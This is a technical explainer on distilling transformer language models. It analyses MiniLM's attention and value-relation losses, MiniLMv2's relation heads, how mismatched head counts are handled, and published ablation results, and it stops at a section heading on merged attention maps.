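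A student can match the teacher's attention map and still move the wrong information. It can also move the right information with a different map. MiniLM addresses only the first problem, because its attention loss still penalises differences from the teacher's map even when they have no effect on the teacher's output.

### The value relation and the two-part loss

Wang and colleagues compare the value vectors of a text with one another, in the same way that attention compares queries with keys. For each head,

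$$R = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{VV^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Row $i$ of this value relation is a probability distribution over tokens, with more weight on those whose values have a larger dot product with token $i$'s. The values in the toy head were (2, 0, 0, 0) for "birds", (0, 2, 0, 2) for "eat" and (2, 0, 2, 0) for "seeds". Dividing their dot products by 2 and applying the softmax gives:

| | with birds | with eat | with seeds |
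|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 |
| eat | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 |
| seeds | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 |

The attention map and the value relation describe different things about the same pair of tokens. The weight from "eat" to "seeds" is 0.665 in the attention map but only 0.018 in the value relation, because the two tokens' value vectors are at right angles.

MiniLM's loss adds a KL divergence for each matrix, averaged over the $h$ heads and $n$ tokens:

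$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{hn}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(A_{i,t}^{\mathrm{tea}} \,\|\, A_{i,t}^{\mathrm{stu}}\right) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(R_{i,t}^{\mathrm{tea}} \,\|\, R_{i,t}^{\mathrm{stu}}\right)\right]$$

Here $A_{i,t}$ and $R_{i,t}$ are row $t$ of head $i$'s attention map and value relation. Both come from the last layer of each model, and the two terms have equal weight. For the student with three identical value vectors, every entry of the value relation is one third. Its attention term is still zero, but its value term is 0.60.

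MiniLM uses no other losses. The student doesn't predict masked words or learn from soft targets, so the loss takes no longer to compute with a larger vocabulary. This saves a lot of computation with a multilingual teacher such as XLM-R, which has a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens compared with BERT's 30,000. For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues distilled BERT-base on English Wikipedia and a collection of books for 400,000 steps. Every student had 12 heads per layer, so each head in the teacher's last layer had one counterpart in the student.

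Each token's value vector also has a dot product with itself, which is its squared length. The value relation therefore reflects the lengths of the value vectors as well as their directions, although Kobayashi and colleagues measured lengths after the output projection and these are lengths before it. A token's dot product with itself can also dominate the relation. Suppose the components of 64-wide value vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A token's scaled dot product with itself is then about 8, while those with other tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a 128-token text, each token puts about 93% of its weight on itself. If the components were half as large, that share would fall to about 5%. How strongly the loss reflects relations between different tokens thus depends heavily on the scale of the teacher's values.

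Such lopsided rows are a good reason to use KL divergence instead of squared error on the probabilities. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LinearARD*, derived the squared-error gradient for a method that uses relations like MiniLM's to repair language models after engineers extend their context windows. With $r_k$ as the weight on token $k$ and $s_k$ as the student's score for it before the softmax,

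$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{SE}}{\partial s_k^{\mathrm{stu}}} = r_k^{\mathrm{stu}}\left[(r_k^{\mathrm{stu}} - r_k^{\mathrm{tea}}) - \sum_j r_j^{\mathrm{stu}}(r_j^{\mathrm{stu}} - r_j^{\mathrm{tea}})\right]$$

where SE is half the sum of squared differences between the weights. This gradient carries the student's own weight as a factor, so it vanishes when the student gives almost nothing to a token that the teacher weights heavily. The KL gradient, as with attention maps, is just the student's weight minus the teacher's. If the teacher splits a row evenly between two tokens and the student gives them 0.001 and 0.999, the gradient for the neglected token is about −0.001 with squared error and −0.499 with KL divergence.

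### Different widths without a conversion matrix

A 64-wide teacher head has an $n \times 64$ value matrix. A student of width 384 with 12 heads has $n \times 32$ value matrices, so the two can't be subtracted. TinyBERT handles a similar mismatch between hidden states with a learned conversion matrix. MiniLM doesn't need one because it compares value relations computed from $VV^\top$, which is $n \times n$ whatever the head's width.

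A small example shows two heads of different widths with the same value relation. Give a four-dimensional teacher head and a two-dimensional student head these values:

| Token | Teacher's value | Student's value |
|---|---|---|
| birds | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.841, 0) |
| eat | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0.841) |
| seeds | (0.7, −0.1, 0.7, −0.1) | (0.505, 0.673) |

The teacher's vectors all have length 1. The dot product of "birds" and "seeds" is 0.6, and dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 0.3. In the student, their dot product is 0.424, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ also gives 0.3. The other pairs match too, so the value relations are equal and the loss is zero. Because the student's divisor is smaller, smaller dot products give the same scores, so its vectors have length 0.841. This factor depends only on the ratio of the dimensions, so it is the same when going from 64 dimensions to 32. The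 shortening is harmless because the student's output projection can scale the result back up.

The match is possible here only because the teacher's three vectors lie in a plane. On a long text, the values of a 64-wide head can span all 64 dimensions, and a 32-wide head then has the same rank limit as it does with attention scores.

Equal value relations pin down a great deal. Two equal softmax rows can come from scores that differ by a constant. Since $VV^\top$ is symmetric, that constant must be the same for every row. It follows that, on any one text,

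$$v_j^{\mathrm{stu}} = c\, v_j^{\mathrm{tea}}\,U + u, \qquad c = \left(\frac{d_k^{\mathrm{stu}}}{d_k^{\mathrm{tea}}}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $U$ preserves the distances between the teacher's value vectors (when the widths are equal, it can be a rotation or reflection) and $u$ is one vector shared by all tokens. If the attention maps also match, the head outputs have the same relationship, because a weighted average of shifted vectors shifts by the same amount. The student's head then moves the same information as the teacher's, written in different coordinates. An attention map alone gives no such guarantee.

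But a single output projection can undo the change of coordinates only if $U$ and $u$ are the same for every text. The loss doesn't directly require this, because it never compares tokens from different texts.

Ignoring rotations is sensible because the output projection can reverse them. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, used such rotations to bring separately trained models closer together before merging their weights. Squared error on the vectors themselves would penalise a rotation. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, measured this penalty on hidden states from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. The squared error between the original vectors and a fully rotated copy was about 700,000, while a loss on their normalised dot products stayed at zero.

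Li and Shen's analysis implies that the value relation is still stricter than the layer's function requires, because it changes when the value space is stretched. Doubling every value vector in the toy head and halving its output projection leaves the layer's output unchanged, but the value relation's weight from "seeds" to itself rises from 0.867 to 0.9997. MiniLM would penalise a student for this difference.

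### Which weights the loss trains

MiniLM's loss depends only on the queries, keys and values in the student's last layer, layer $M$. Let $H$ be the hidden states entering that layer, and let $G_Q$, $G_K$ and $G_V$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to one head's queries, keys and values. Then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W^Q} = H^\top G_Q, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W^K} = H^\top G_K, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W^V} = H^\top G_V$$

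and the gradient that passes down to the layers below is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial H} = \sum_{\mathrm{heads}}\left(G_Q W^{Q\top} + G_K W^{K\top} + G_V W^{V\top}\right)$$

Through $H$, the loss trains the token embeddings and the complete layers 1 to $M-1$, including their output projections and feed-forward networks. In the last layer it trains only the three matrices that produce queries, keys and values, along with the query and value biases. The key bias gets no gradient because it adds the same amount to every score in a row.

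The loss doesn't depend on anything in the student's last layer after the attention weights and values, so that layer's output projection, feed-forward network and both normalisations get no gradient. In a BERT-style layer, the output projection and feed-forward network hold three quarters of the weights, about 1.3 million at width 384. These untrained weights are an eighth of all the layer weights in a six-layer student and a quarter in a three-layer one.

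The output of a freshly distilled student's last layer is therefore untrained. This does limited damage because users fine-tune the student before using it, which trains the remaining weights on labelled examples. The layer also adds its result to the hidden states it receives, so what the lower layers have learned can reach the classifier even while the last feed-forward network is close to its random initialization. But a small task such as RTE has only about 2,500 training examples for fine-tuning, and without further training the student can't predict masked words as BERT can.

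Han's other experiments show why the weights that take a representation as input matter. He restored a corrupted language model's hidden states until their similarity to the original's, measured from the dot products between examples, reached about 0.99. The model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts text, was still 100 to 10,000 times higher than the original's. Matching the output probabilities instead brought perplexity to within about 1% of the original's, although the hidden states were no better aligned. These experiments repaired damaged models rather than distilling models into smaller ones, so the numbers don't apply to MiniLM. But in either case, matching the geometry of a set of vectors doesn't train the weights that come after them.

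The loss also does not directly measure attention in the student's lower layers. A six-layer student with 12 heads per layer produces 72 attention maps for a text, and MiniLM compares only the 12 in the last layer with the teacher's. The other 60 affect the loss only through the queries, keys and values they help produce in the last layer. They could resemble maps in the teacher's lower layers, but a low loss is not evidence that they do.

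### What value relations add

Wang and colleagues tested the value loss on students with six, four and three layers, all 384 wide. They either removed this loss or replaced it with squared error on the value vectors, using a learned matrix to convert the student's values to the teacher's width. SQuAD 2.0 scores are F1, and the others are accuracy. SST-2 is a GLUE task in which the model classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

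| Student | Loss on values | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | Value relation | 72.4 | 82.2 | 91.0 |
| 6 layers | Squared error | 71.4 | 82.0 | 90.8 |
| 6 layers | None | 71.0 | 80.9 | 89.9 |
| 4 layers | Value relation | 69.4 | 80.3 | 90.2 |
| 4 layers | Squared error | 68.3 | 80.1 | 89.9 |
| 4 layers | None | 67.5 | 79.0 | 89.2 |
| 3 layers | Value relation | 66.2 | 78.8 | 89.3 |
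| 3 layers | Squared error | 65.5 | 78.4 | 89.3 |
| 3 layers | None | 64.2 | 77.8 | 88.3 |

Removing the value loss lowers the score in all nine comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.0 points on SQuAD and by 1.0 to 1.3 points on the other tasks. Each score is an average of four fine-tuning runs. The consistent drop shows that the value loss is a useful training signal.

It is harder to say why the value loss helps, because removing it also leaves the last layer's value matrix untrained during distillation. The attention map doesn't depend on the values, so without the value loss, $G_V$ is zero. Fine-tuning then has to train the value matrix as well as the output projection and feed-forward network. Some of the drop may come from this rather than from losing information about how the teacher's values relate.

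The squared-error students help separate the two explanations, because their value matrices were trained. On MNLI and SST-2 they recover most of the drop, and the three-layer student recovers all of it on SST-2. The remaining gaps are 0.2 to 0.4 points on MNLI and at most 0.3 on SST-2, where 0.3 points is about three of the 872 development sentences. For these two tasks, having some target for the values seems to matter more than the choice of target. On SQuAD, though, value relations still beat squared error by 0.7 to 1.1 points. A loss on relations between tokens might help more there because finding an answer in a paragraph requires comparing many tokens, but the experiment doesn't test this.

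Insensitivity to rotation does not easily explain the advantage either. The learned conversion matrix in the squared-error version can compensate for rotations too, and for stretches that the value relation would penalise. The stricter value-relation loss may have done better because a flexible matrix lets the student get a low loss with values whose distances and angles are quite unlike the teacher's, which the student's later layers must then correct. In MiniLM, however, the only weights after the matched values are in the last layer, and fine-tuning trains them with either loss.

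More recent evidence comes from a student whose value matrices were already trained, because it was the same size as its teacher and started from the teacher's weights. Yang and colleagues changed the position encoding of LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to extend its context window. This lowered its average on four short-text benchmarks from 59.85 to 31.33. They then trained the altered model to match the original's relations among queries, keys and values in every layer, which raised the average to 56.05. Without the value relations, it reached 54.27. The 1.78-point difference suggests that value relations can help by keeping the values from drifting while training changes the rest of the attention computation. However, it comes from one model and one result per setting, and the experiment restored a model rather than compressing one.

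Wang and colleagues also tried matching relations between hidden states, which would also have trained the last layer's output projection and feed-forward network. They report that the students' performance was unstable across different teachers, but give neither figures nor an explanation. They kept the loss on attention maps and value relations, so those parts of the student's last layer are trained only during fine-tuning.

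## Matching query, key and value relations across different head counts: MiniLMv2

TinyBERT and MiniLM both require the student to have the same number of attention heads as the teacher, because their losses add up one comparison per head. Neither can therefore train a 12-head student of BERT-large. *LEAF*, a 2025 method for distilling models that turn texts into vectors for search, avoids MiniLM's loss partly for this reason. *GoiBERT* (2026), a compressed Vietnamese model, averages each layer's attention maps before comparing them.

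*MiniLMv2* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2020) removed the restriction on head counts by no longer using attention maps as the target. Each entry of a map comes from a sum over all the dimensions of one head, followed by a softmax, so sixteen maps don't determine what twelve would look like. Queries, keys and values are easier to regroup into a different number of heads because they are lists of numbers.

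### Relation heads

MiniLMv2 joins the queries of all the heads in a layer end to end, which gives each token one long query vector. It then cuts this vector into $g$ slices of equal width, and does the same with keys and values. Each slice is a relation head. Teacher and student use the same $g$, so their slices pair up even if they have different numbers of attention heads. $g$ only has to divide the vector widths of both models.

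Let $X$ and $Y$ each stand for queries, keys or values, and let $X_a$ be the $n \times d_r$ matrix that holds slice $a$ for all $n$ tokens. The self-attention relation between them is

$$R^{XY}_a = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{X_a Y_a^\top}{\sqrt{d_r}}\right)$$

where $d_r$ is each model's own slice width. The loss compares these relations row by row, for a chosen set $P$ of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{XY \in P}\frac{1}{gn}\sum_{a=1}^{g}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(R^{XY,\mathrm{tea}}_{a,t}\,\|\,R^{XY,\mathrm{stu}}_{a,t}\right)$$

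Queries, keys and values can be paired in nine ways. By default, Wang and colleagues use three of these pairs, Q-Q, K-K and V-V, and weight them equally. The student's relations come from its last layer, and the teacher's come from one layer that the designer picks.

MiniLM is a special case of this loss, with the pairs Q-K and V-V and $g = 12$. When $g$ equals the number of attention heads, the Q-K relation is the attention map and V-V is the value relation. The default MiniLMv2 loss has no Q-K term, so it doesn't compare attention maps.

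MiniLMv2 also does not identify which student heads correspond to which teacher heads. In the version of the loss distributed with PaddlePaddle (2021), an open-source machine-learning framework, a reshape operation splits the vectors in the order the model stores them. The loss then compares each student slice with the teacher slice in the same position. This is harmless for a student that starts from random weights, for the same reason as in TinyBERT.

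Using more relation heads takes more memory. With a BERT-base teacher, Wang and colleagues use 48 relation heads, so the three default pairs produce 144 matrices per text in each model, compared with MiniLM's 24. For a text of 512 tokens, that is 38 million numbers instead of 6 million, and all nine pairs would need 113 million. Yang and colleagues, who apply the same three relations to language models with long contexts, avoid storing the matrices by computing them block by block, keeping one normalising number per row, and recomputing the blocks to calculate gradients. Memory use then grows linearly with text length, although the amount of arithmetic still grows quadratically.

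The default recipe has lasted. *TiME* (2025) uses it, with the same three relations at equal weight, to train small encoders for single languages.

### From 16 heads to 12

BERT-large shows the effect of splitting the query, key and value vectors when the teacher and student have different numbers of heads. Its student in these experiments is 384 wide and, like all the students Wang and colleagues trained, has 12 heads. The BERT-base setting is included for comparison.

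| Model | Width | Attention heads | Relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, teacher | 1024 | 16, each 64 wide | 64, each 16 wide |
| Its student | 384 | 12, each 32 wide | 64, each 6 wide |
| BERT-base, teacher | 768 | 12, each 64 wide | 48, each 16 wide |
| Its student | 384 | 12, each 32 wide | 48, each 8 wide |

Four slices make up exactly one head in BERT-large, but the slices don't line up with the heads in its student, because the student's head size, 32, is not a multiple of its slice size, 6. Slice 6, for example, covers dimensions 31 to 36, which are the last two dimensions of head 1 and the first four of head 2. Eight of the student's 64 slices straddle two heads. Wang and colleagues point out that the method allows a relation head to be a fragment of one attention head or to contain fragments of several.

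The straddling slices result from a larger mismatch. Each teacher head is matched against four slices, or 24 consecutive student dimensions, but the student's own heads are 32 dimensions wide. The teacher's second head therefore corresponds to student dimensions 25 to 48, which are the last quarter of the student's head 1 and the first half of its head 2.

Suppose that training went perfectly and the student matched all nine relations, including Q-K. Its first head would still not have the attention map of any teacher head. Adding up the matched Q-K scores slice by slice, with the different divisors taken into account, gives

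$$S_1^{\mathrm{stu}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{24}{32}}\; S_1^{\mathrm{tea}} + E$$

apart from a constant in each row, which the softmax ignores. Here $E$ is what dimensions 25 to 32 contribute, and those dimensions are busy imitating the teacher's second head. So the student's first head would attend according to a mixture of two teacher heads.

The default loss uses only the concatenated query, key and value vectors from the student's last layer, so it doesn't depend on how many attention heads that layer has. Regrouping the same 384 dimensions into 6 or 24 heads would change the layer's attention maps but not the relations or the loss.

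This misalignment doesn't arise with BERT-base, because four slices make one head in both teacher and student. A student with 16 heads, each 24 wide, would also avoid it with BERT-large. Wang and colleagues did not compare such a student with the 12-head one, so their results don't show whether the misalignment makes the student worse.

### Matching Q-Q and K-K does not fix the attention map

A two-token example shows that a student can match the teacher's relations among queries and among keys and still have a different attention map, even though attention scores are products of queries and keys.

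Take a head two dimensions wide, and let the teacher's queries and keys both be the identity matrix:

$$Q^{\mathrm{tea}} = K^{\mathrm{tea}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $QK^\top$ is also the identity. After division by $\sqrt{2}$ and the softmax, each token gives itself a weight of 0.670 and the other token 0.330. Now give the student the same queries, but swap the two rows of its keys:

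$$Q^{\mathrm{stu}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad K^{\mathrm{stu}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The student's $QQ^\top$ and $KK^\top$ are both still the identity, so its Q-Q and K-K relations equal the teacher's and the loss on them is zero. But its $QK^\top$ is now the swapped matrix, so each token gives the other token an attention weight of 0.670 and itself 0.330. If all the queries and keys were three times as long, each teacher token would give itself a weight of 0.998, and each student token would give that weight to the other token.

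The failure isn't confined to one text. Because the teacher's key matrix here is the identity, swapping its rows is the same as swapping its columns, and a student can swap the columns on every text by swapping two columns of $W^K$. More generally, suppose the student's queries are $QU$ and its keys are $KT$, where $Q$ and $K$ are the teacher's and $U$ and $T$ are any two rotations or reflections. Then

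$$QU(QU)^\top = QQ^\top, \qquad KT(KT)^\top = KK^\top, \qquad QU(KT)^\top = Q\,UT^\top K^\top$$

The first two products match the teacher's for any $U$ and $T$. The third gives the teacher's attention scores if $U = T$, but the loss doesn't require them to be equal. The V-V relation doesn't constrain them either, because it contains neither queries nor keys. Adding a Q-K term would fix this, because if all the dot products within and between queries and keys match, the student's queries and keys can differ from the teacher's only by one shared rotation or reflection, which cancels in their dot products.

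A student trained from random weights is quite likely to run into this. Initial weights normally come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so every starting point has an equally probable counterpart in which the last layer's $W^Q$ has the opposite sign. Flipping that sign leaves the Q-Q relations unchanged, along with the gradients that reach the layers below. The standard optimisers treat positive and negative weights alike, so the two runs differ only in the sign of that $W^Q$ and have the same loss throughout. One trained student has attention scores $S$ in its last layer and the other has $-S$, so one attends most to the tokens that the other attends to least. Default MiniLMv2 training does not favour either student, so any correction to the last layer's attention has to happen during fine-tuning.

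This argument doesn't apply to the lower layers. Their attention maps affect the hidden states from which the last layer computes its queries, keys and values, so an error in those maps can raise the loss.

### The same map with different relations

Conversely, two heads can have the same attention scores but different query relations. Li and Shen's change of basis, which replaces $Q$ with $QM$ and $K$ with $K(M^{-1})^\top$, leaves the attention scores unchanged because $M$ and its inverse cancel. But the dot products among the queries become $QMM^\top Q^\top$, which generally differ from $QQ^\top$ unless $M$ is a rotation or reflection. In the two-token example, let $M$ double the first dimension and halve the second. The queries become (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the keys (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). Each token still attends to itself with a weight of 0.670, but in the Q-Q relation that self-weight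 changes from 0.670 to 0.944 for the first token and 0.544 for the second. MiniLMv2 would penalise a student for this difference, although its head behaves exactly like the teacher's.

Matching the K-K relation also requires the student to reproduce the effect of the teacher's key bias, even though that bias has no effect on the teacher's attention map. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Multi-Head Attention* that BERT's key bias can be deleted for this reason. In the K-K relation, however, adding a vector $b$ to every key adds $b \cdot k_j$ to token $j$'s score, and this term varies from token to token.

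Matching Q-Q and K-K relations and matching the attention map each penalise some differences that the other permits, so neither is stricter than the other.

### Which relations help

Wang and colleagues compared sets of relations on a six-layer student of BERT-base with a hidden size of 384, using 12 relation heads. SQuAD 2.0 scores are F1 and the others are accuracy.

| Relations | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
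|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Q, K-K and V-V | 72.8 | 82.2 | 91.5 | 82.2 |
| K-K and V-V | 71.6 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 81.4 |
| Q-Q and V-V | 71.9 | 81.9 | 90.5 | 81.4 |
| Q-Q and K-K | 71.5 | 81.6 | 90.5 | 81.2 |
| Q-K and V-V | 72.4 | 82.2 | 91.0 | 81.9 |

Removing any one of the three relations lowers the average by 0.8 to 1.0 points. These ablations have the same weakness as the value ablation in MiniLM, because removing a relation also leaves one of the last layer's matrices untrained.

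The last row avoids this problem because Q-K and V-V together train all three matrices. It also compares MiniLM's loss with MiniLMv2's, using 12 relation heads. MiniLMv2's loss, which leaves out the attention map, does slightly better, by 0.4 points on SQuAD and 0.5 on SST-2, with no difference on MNLI.

The Q-K and V-V scores are identical to those published for MiniLM's six-layer student, which Wang and colleagues trained at a peak learning rate of 0.0003. The stated rate for MiniLMv2 is 0.0006. If the Q-K and V-V row repeats the old scores while the other students were trained at the new rate, the difference in learning rate may account for some of the gap in scores.

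MiniLMv2 also scored higher than MiniLM in a second comparison, which used a version of BERT-large as the teacher and a 12-layer student. Both methods matched an upper-middle teacher layer. MiniLMv2 scored 80.7 on SQuAD, 85.7 on MNLI and 92.3 on SST-2, compared with 80.3, 85.2 and 91.5 for MiniLM. This comparison tests all of MiniLMv2's changes together, including the finer slices. MiniLM's loss also requires a 16-head student with this teacher, so the two students may have had different head counts.

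Adding the other six relations to the default three changes the student's scores little. Wang and colleagues tested this on six combinations of teacher and student, with three tasks each. Of the 18 scores, 11 rose, four fell and three stayed the same, for an average gain of about 0.2 points. Students of BERT benefited most, with nine of their 12 scores rising and one falling. Students of RoBERTa-large, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, lost 0.4 points on SQuAD at both sizes. Wang and colleagues kept the three default relations to save computation.

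The small gain matters for the question of transfer because the added relations include Q-K, which stops queries and keys from rotating separately. If a poorly matched attention map in the last layer were limiting the default students, adding Q-K should have helped more. Fine-tuning may easily correct that layer's attention. But the experiment adds six relations at once, so the effect of Q-K alone is unknown.

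### How finely to cut

The number of relation heads makes a modest difference. Wang and colleagues varied it for six-layer, 384-wide students of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, which both have 12 attention heads.

| Relation heads | Each teacher slice covers | BERT, SQuAD 2.0 | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, SQuAD 2.0 | RoBERTa, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | two heads | 71.9 | 81.9 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| 12 | one head | 72.8 | 82.2 | 75.0 | 82.9 |
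| 24 | half a head | 72.7 | 82.2 | 74.9 | 83.0 |
| 48 | a quarter of a head | 73.0 | 82.4 | 75.7 | 83.4 |

Increasing the number of relation heads from 6 to 48 raises SQuAD scores by 1.1 points with BERT as the teacher and 1.2 with RoBERTa, and MNLI scores by 0.5 and 0.6. The effects of smaller increases are hard to interpret because a student in the main results with the same teacher, size and default of 48 relation heads scores 82.8 on MNLI, 0.4 points higher than in this table. Some other training setting evidently matters about as much as the number of heads.

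If attention heads were the natural units of what the student learns, one might expect scores to jump when each slice covers exactly one head and improve little after that. BERT's SQuAD scores fit this pattern, with 0.9 of the 1.1-point gain reached by 12 relation heads. But more than half of RoBERTa's gain on SQuAD, and most of its gain on MNLI, comes from cutting heads into pieces.

### Finer structure or a richer signal

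Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to more relation heads capturing finer-grained knowledge of the teacher's self-attention, which lets the student imitate it more deeply. Part of this explanation is mathematically sound. The dot products of a whole head are the sums of the dot products of its slices, so a student that matches every slice perfectly also matches every coarser grouping of those slices, though matching a coarser grouping doesn't guarantee matching each slice. Using more relation heads therefore makes the student reproduce more about the teacher's vectors.

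The extra detail may not belong to the teacher's attention. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves its attention scores and the Q-Q relation of the whole head unchanged, but it changes the relations of the head's slices. For example, suppose the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) are cut into slices one dimension wide. In the first slice, the second token's row of the Q-Q relation is (0.5, 0.5). Rotating both queries by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), changes that row to (0.27, 0.73). Two teachers with identical attention can therefore give their students different targets, because the contents of a slice depend on the coordinates that the teacher's training happened to settle on.

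Narrower slices also make the targets softer, which could help for reasons unrelated to attention structure. A token's dot product with itself dominates its row less when the slice is narrow. In the earlier example of a 128-token text, each token put 93% of its weight on itself with 64-wide vectors. That share would be about 21% with 16-wide slices. With 128-wide slices it would be about 99.7%, leaving the student almost nothing to learn about the other tokens. Raising the softmax temperature might have much the same effect as using more relation heads, but Wang and colleagues don't report trying it.

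Udagawa, Trivedi and colleagues at IBM saw little justification in the original work for why the method succeeds, and built a variant to find out. In *A Comparative Analysis of Task-Agnostic Distillation Methods for Compressing Transformer Language Models* (2023), they replaced the relations with the vectors themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{direct}} = \sum_{X \in \{Q,K,V\}}\sum_{a=1}^{g}\mathrm{MSE}\left(X_a^{\mathrm{stu}}\,W_{X,a},\; X_a^{\mathrm{tea}}\right)$$

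Each $W_{X,a}$ is a learned conversion matrix that the student doesn't keep. These matrices can stretch vectors as well as rotate them, and queries and keys have separate matrices. With rotation alone, a perfect match would give the student the teacher's dot products among queries, among keys and among values, which MiniLMv2 aims to match. The stretching and the separate matrices make this variant, DirectMiniLM, even less tied to the teacher's attention map than MiniLMv2 is.

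MiniLMv2 works about as well as DirectMiniLM on English. On GLUE without CoLA, the best full-width six-layer students from both methods averaged 84.4. With a multilingual teacher, the narrower six-layer students averaged 81.0 with MiniLMv2 and 81.1 with DirectMiniLM. MiniLMv2 was better by 0.2 to 2.2 points across four student sizes on XNLI, which tests a model in 15 languages after fine-tuning in English only. Udagawa and colleagues suggest that relations between tokens carry more meaning than individual vectors, and that MiniLMv2 benefits from having no conversion matrices to learn. Their students all had 12 heads, like their teachers, so they did not test unequal head counts.

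Yang and colleagues' restoration experiments explicitly aimed to recover the teacher's attention. On LLaMA2-7B, matching the attention maps directly brought the short-text average to 53.84, compared with 56.05 from matching all three relations and 54.27 from matching only Q-Q and K-K. They acknowledge that these relations don't determine the attention scores, but found them more stable to train on. Their student started from the teacher's weights, which gave it an advantage over a randomly initialised one. Its queries and keys already shared the teacher's orientation, and nothing in particular about the training would rotate them away from it.

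The same work shows a practical reason to prefer Q-Q, K-K and V-V relations in newer models, where several query heads often share one key head. LLaMA3-8B has 32 query heads but only eight heads for keys and values, so its joined queries are four times as wide as its joined keys. If both are cut into the same number of slices, the query slices can't be multiplied by the key slices, which rules out a Q-K relation of MiniLMv2's type. Q-Q, K-K and V-V avoid this problem because they never multiply queries by keys. Using these relations and a short phase of ordinary training on long texts, Yang and colleagues recovered 94.2% of the model's original short-text average after its context extension.

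On balance, the evidence suggests that MiniLMv2's relations provide a rich training signal about the teacher's queries, keys and values, and that this signal is not organised by head. The default loss does not depend on where the student's heads begin and end, and it does not determine the last layer's attention map. A variant even less closely tied to that map performs as well on English tasks. This is less surprising given Cordonnier and colleagues' finding that the heads in a BERT-base layer compute their queries and keys largely from the same directions in the hidden states, with a third of the dimensions capturing almost all of the layer's combined query–key product. Because the heads share much of the information they use, a student can learn it without learning which head uses which part.

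Head boundaries still matter to what a layer computes, since each softmax applies to the scores of one head. When Cordonnier and colleagues rewrote trained layers so that all heads shared one set of dimensions, each head still needed its own weights over those dimensions. MiniLMv2's default loss has no counterpart to those weights. To test how much the teacher's division into heads contributes, one could apply a different random rotation to each of its concatenated queries, keys and values before splitting them into relation heads. If students trained on the rotated vectors did just as well, the benefit could not come from anything specific to the teacher's individual heads.

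## Averaging and merging heads when teacher and student have different numbers

MiniLMv2 handles unequal head counts by concatenating the queries, keys and values across heads and splitting each into relation heads, and its default loss no longer compares attention maps. Other methods still match attention maps but don't pair each student head with one teacher head. The simplest of these averages the attention maps of all the heads in a layer.

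### Averaging all the heads

The teacher of *GoiBERT*, a Vietnamese model called BamiBERT, has 12 heads per layer, while the two students have six and eight. If $A_i$ is the map of head $i$ in a layer with $h$ heads, the layer's average map is

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h} A_i$$

The attention loss is the mean squared error between the student's and teacher's attention maps, each averaged over its model's heads. Both averaged maps are $n \times n$ for an $n$-token text, so the two models can have different numbers of heads.

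Suppose a teacher layer has two heads. In the first, every token attends only to itself. In the second, every token attends only to the previous token, except that the first token has no predecessor and attends to itself. For "birds eat seeds", the average map is:

| | on birds | on eat | on seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| eat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| seeds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A four-head student with two heads of each kind matches this average. So does a four-head student in which every head splits its attention evenly between the token and the one before it. The loss is zero for both, although no head in the second student reproduces either of the teacher's two attention patterns.

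Averaging also dilutes rare patterns. If one of BamiBERT's 12 heads puts all of a verb's attention on its object and the others give the object no weight, the object gets a weight of only 0.083 in the average. If the student's average puts that 0.083 on the separator instead and is otherwise correct, the mean squared error for the verb's row in a 256-token text is about 0.00005. That is probably too small to matter next to GoiBERT's hidden-state loss, which has the same weight as the attention loss.

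GoiBERT's results don't show whether the averaged maps help train the student, because no experiment removes the attention loss alone. After distillation on general text, the larger student scored 76.2 on ViNLI, a Vietnamese inference task, compared with 45.0 without any pretraining. That gain could come from the pretraining itself or from matching the teacher's hidden states, which the student also learned to do at every layer.

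In *AfroXLMR-Comet*, Raju, S and colleagues (2025) compressed a model for African languages. They averaged the 16 heads in the teacher's last layer into one attention map and the eight in the student's into another. They then passed the student's flattened map through a learned matrix before comparing it with the teacher's, to bridge "remaining dimensional differences", although the two maps already have the same size. For 128-token texts, a full matrix of this kind would have 268 million weights, nearly four times as many as the student. It could also turn a very different student map into a good copy of the teacher's, so a low loss would not show that the attention patterns match. The student averaged 65.3 on sentiment classification in five languages, compared with the teacher's 73.2, but the comparison does not include the same student trained without the attention loss.

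*Drive-KD* (2026), which distils vision-language models for driving, also averages heads before matching them. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) averages heads in the last layer, even though its teacher and student have the same number of heads. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) instead pools selected heads, weighted by their causal importance.

### Merged maps are not merged functions

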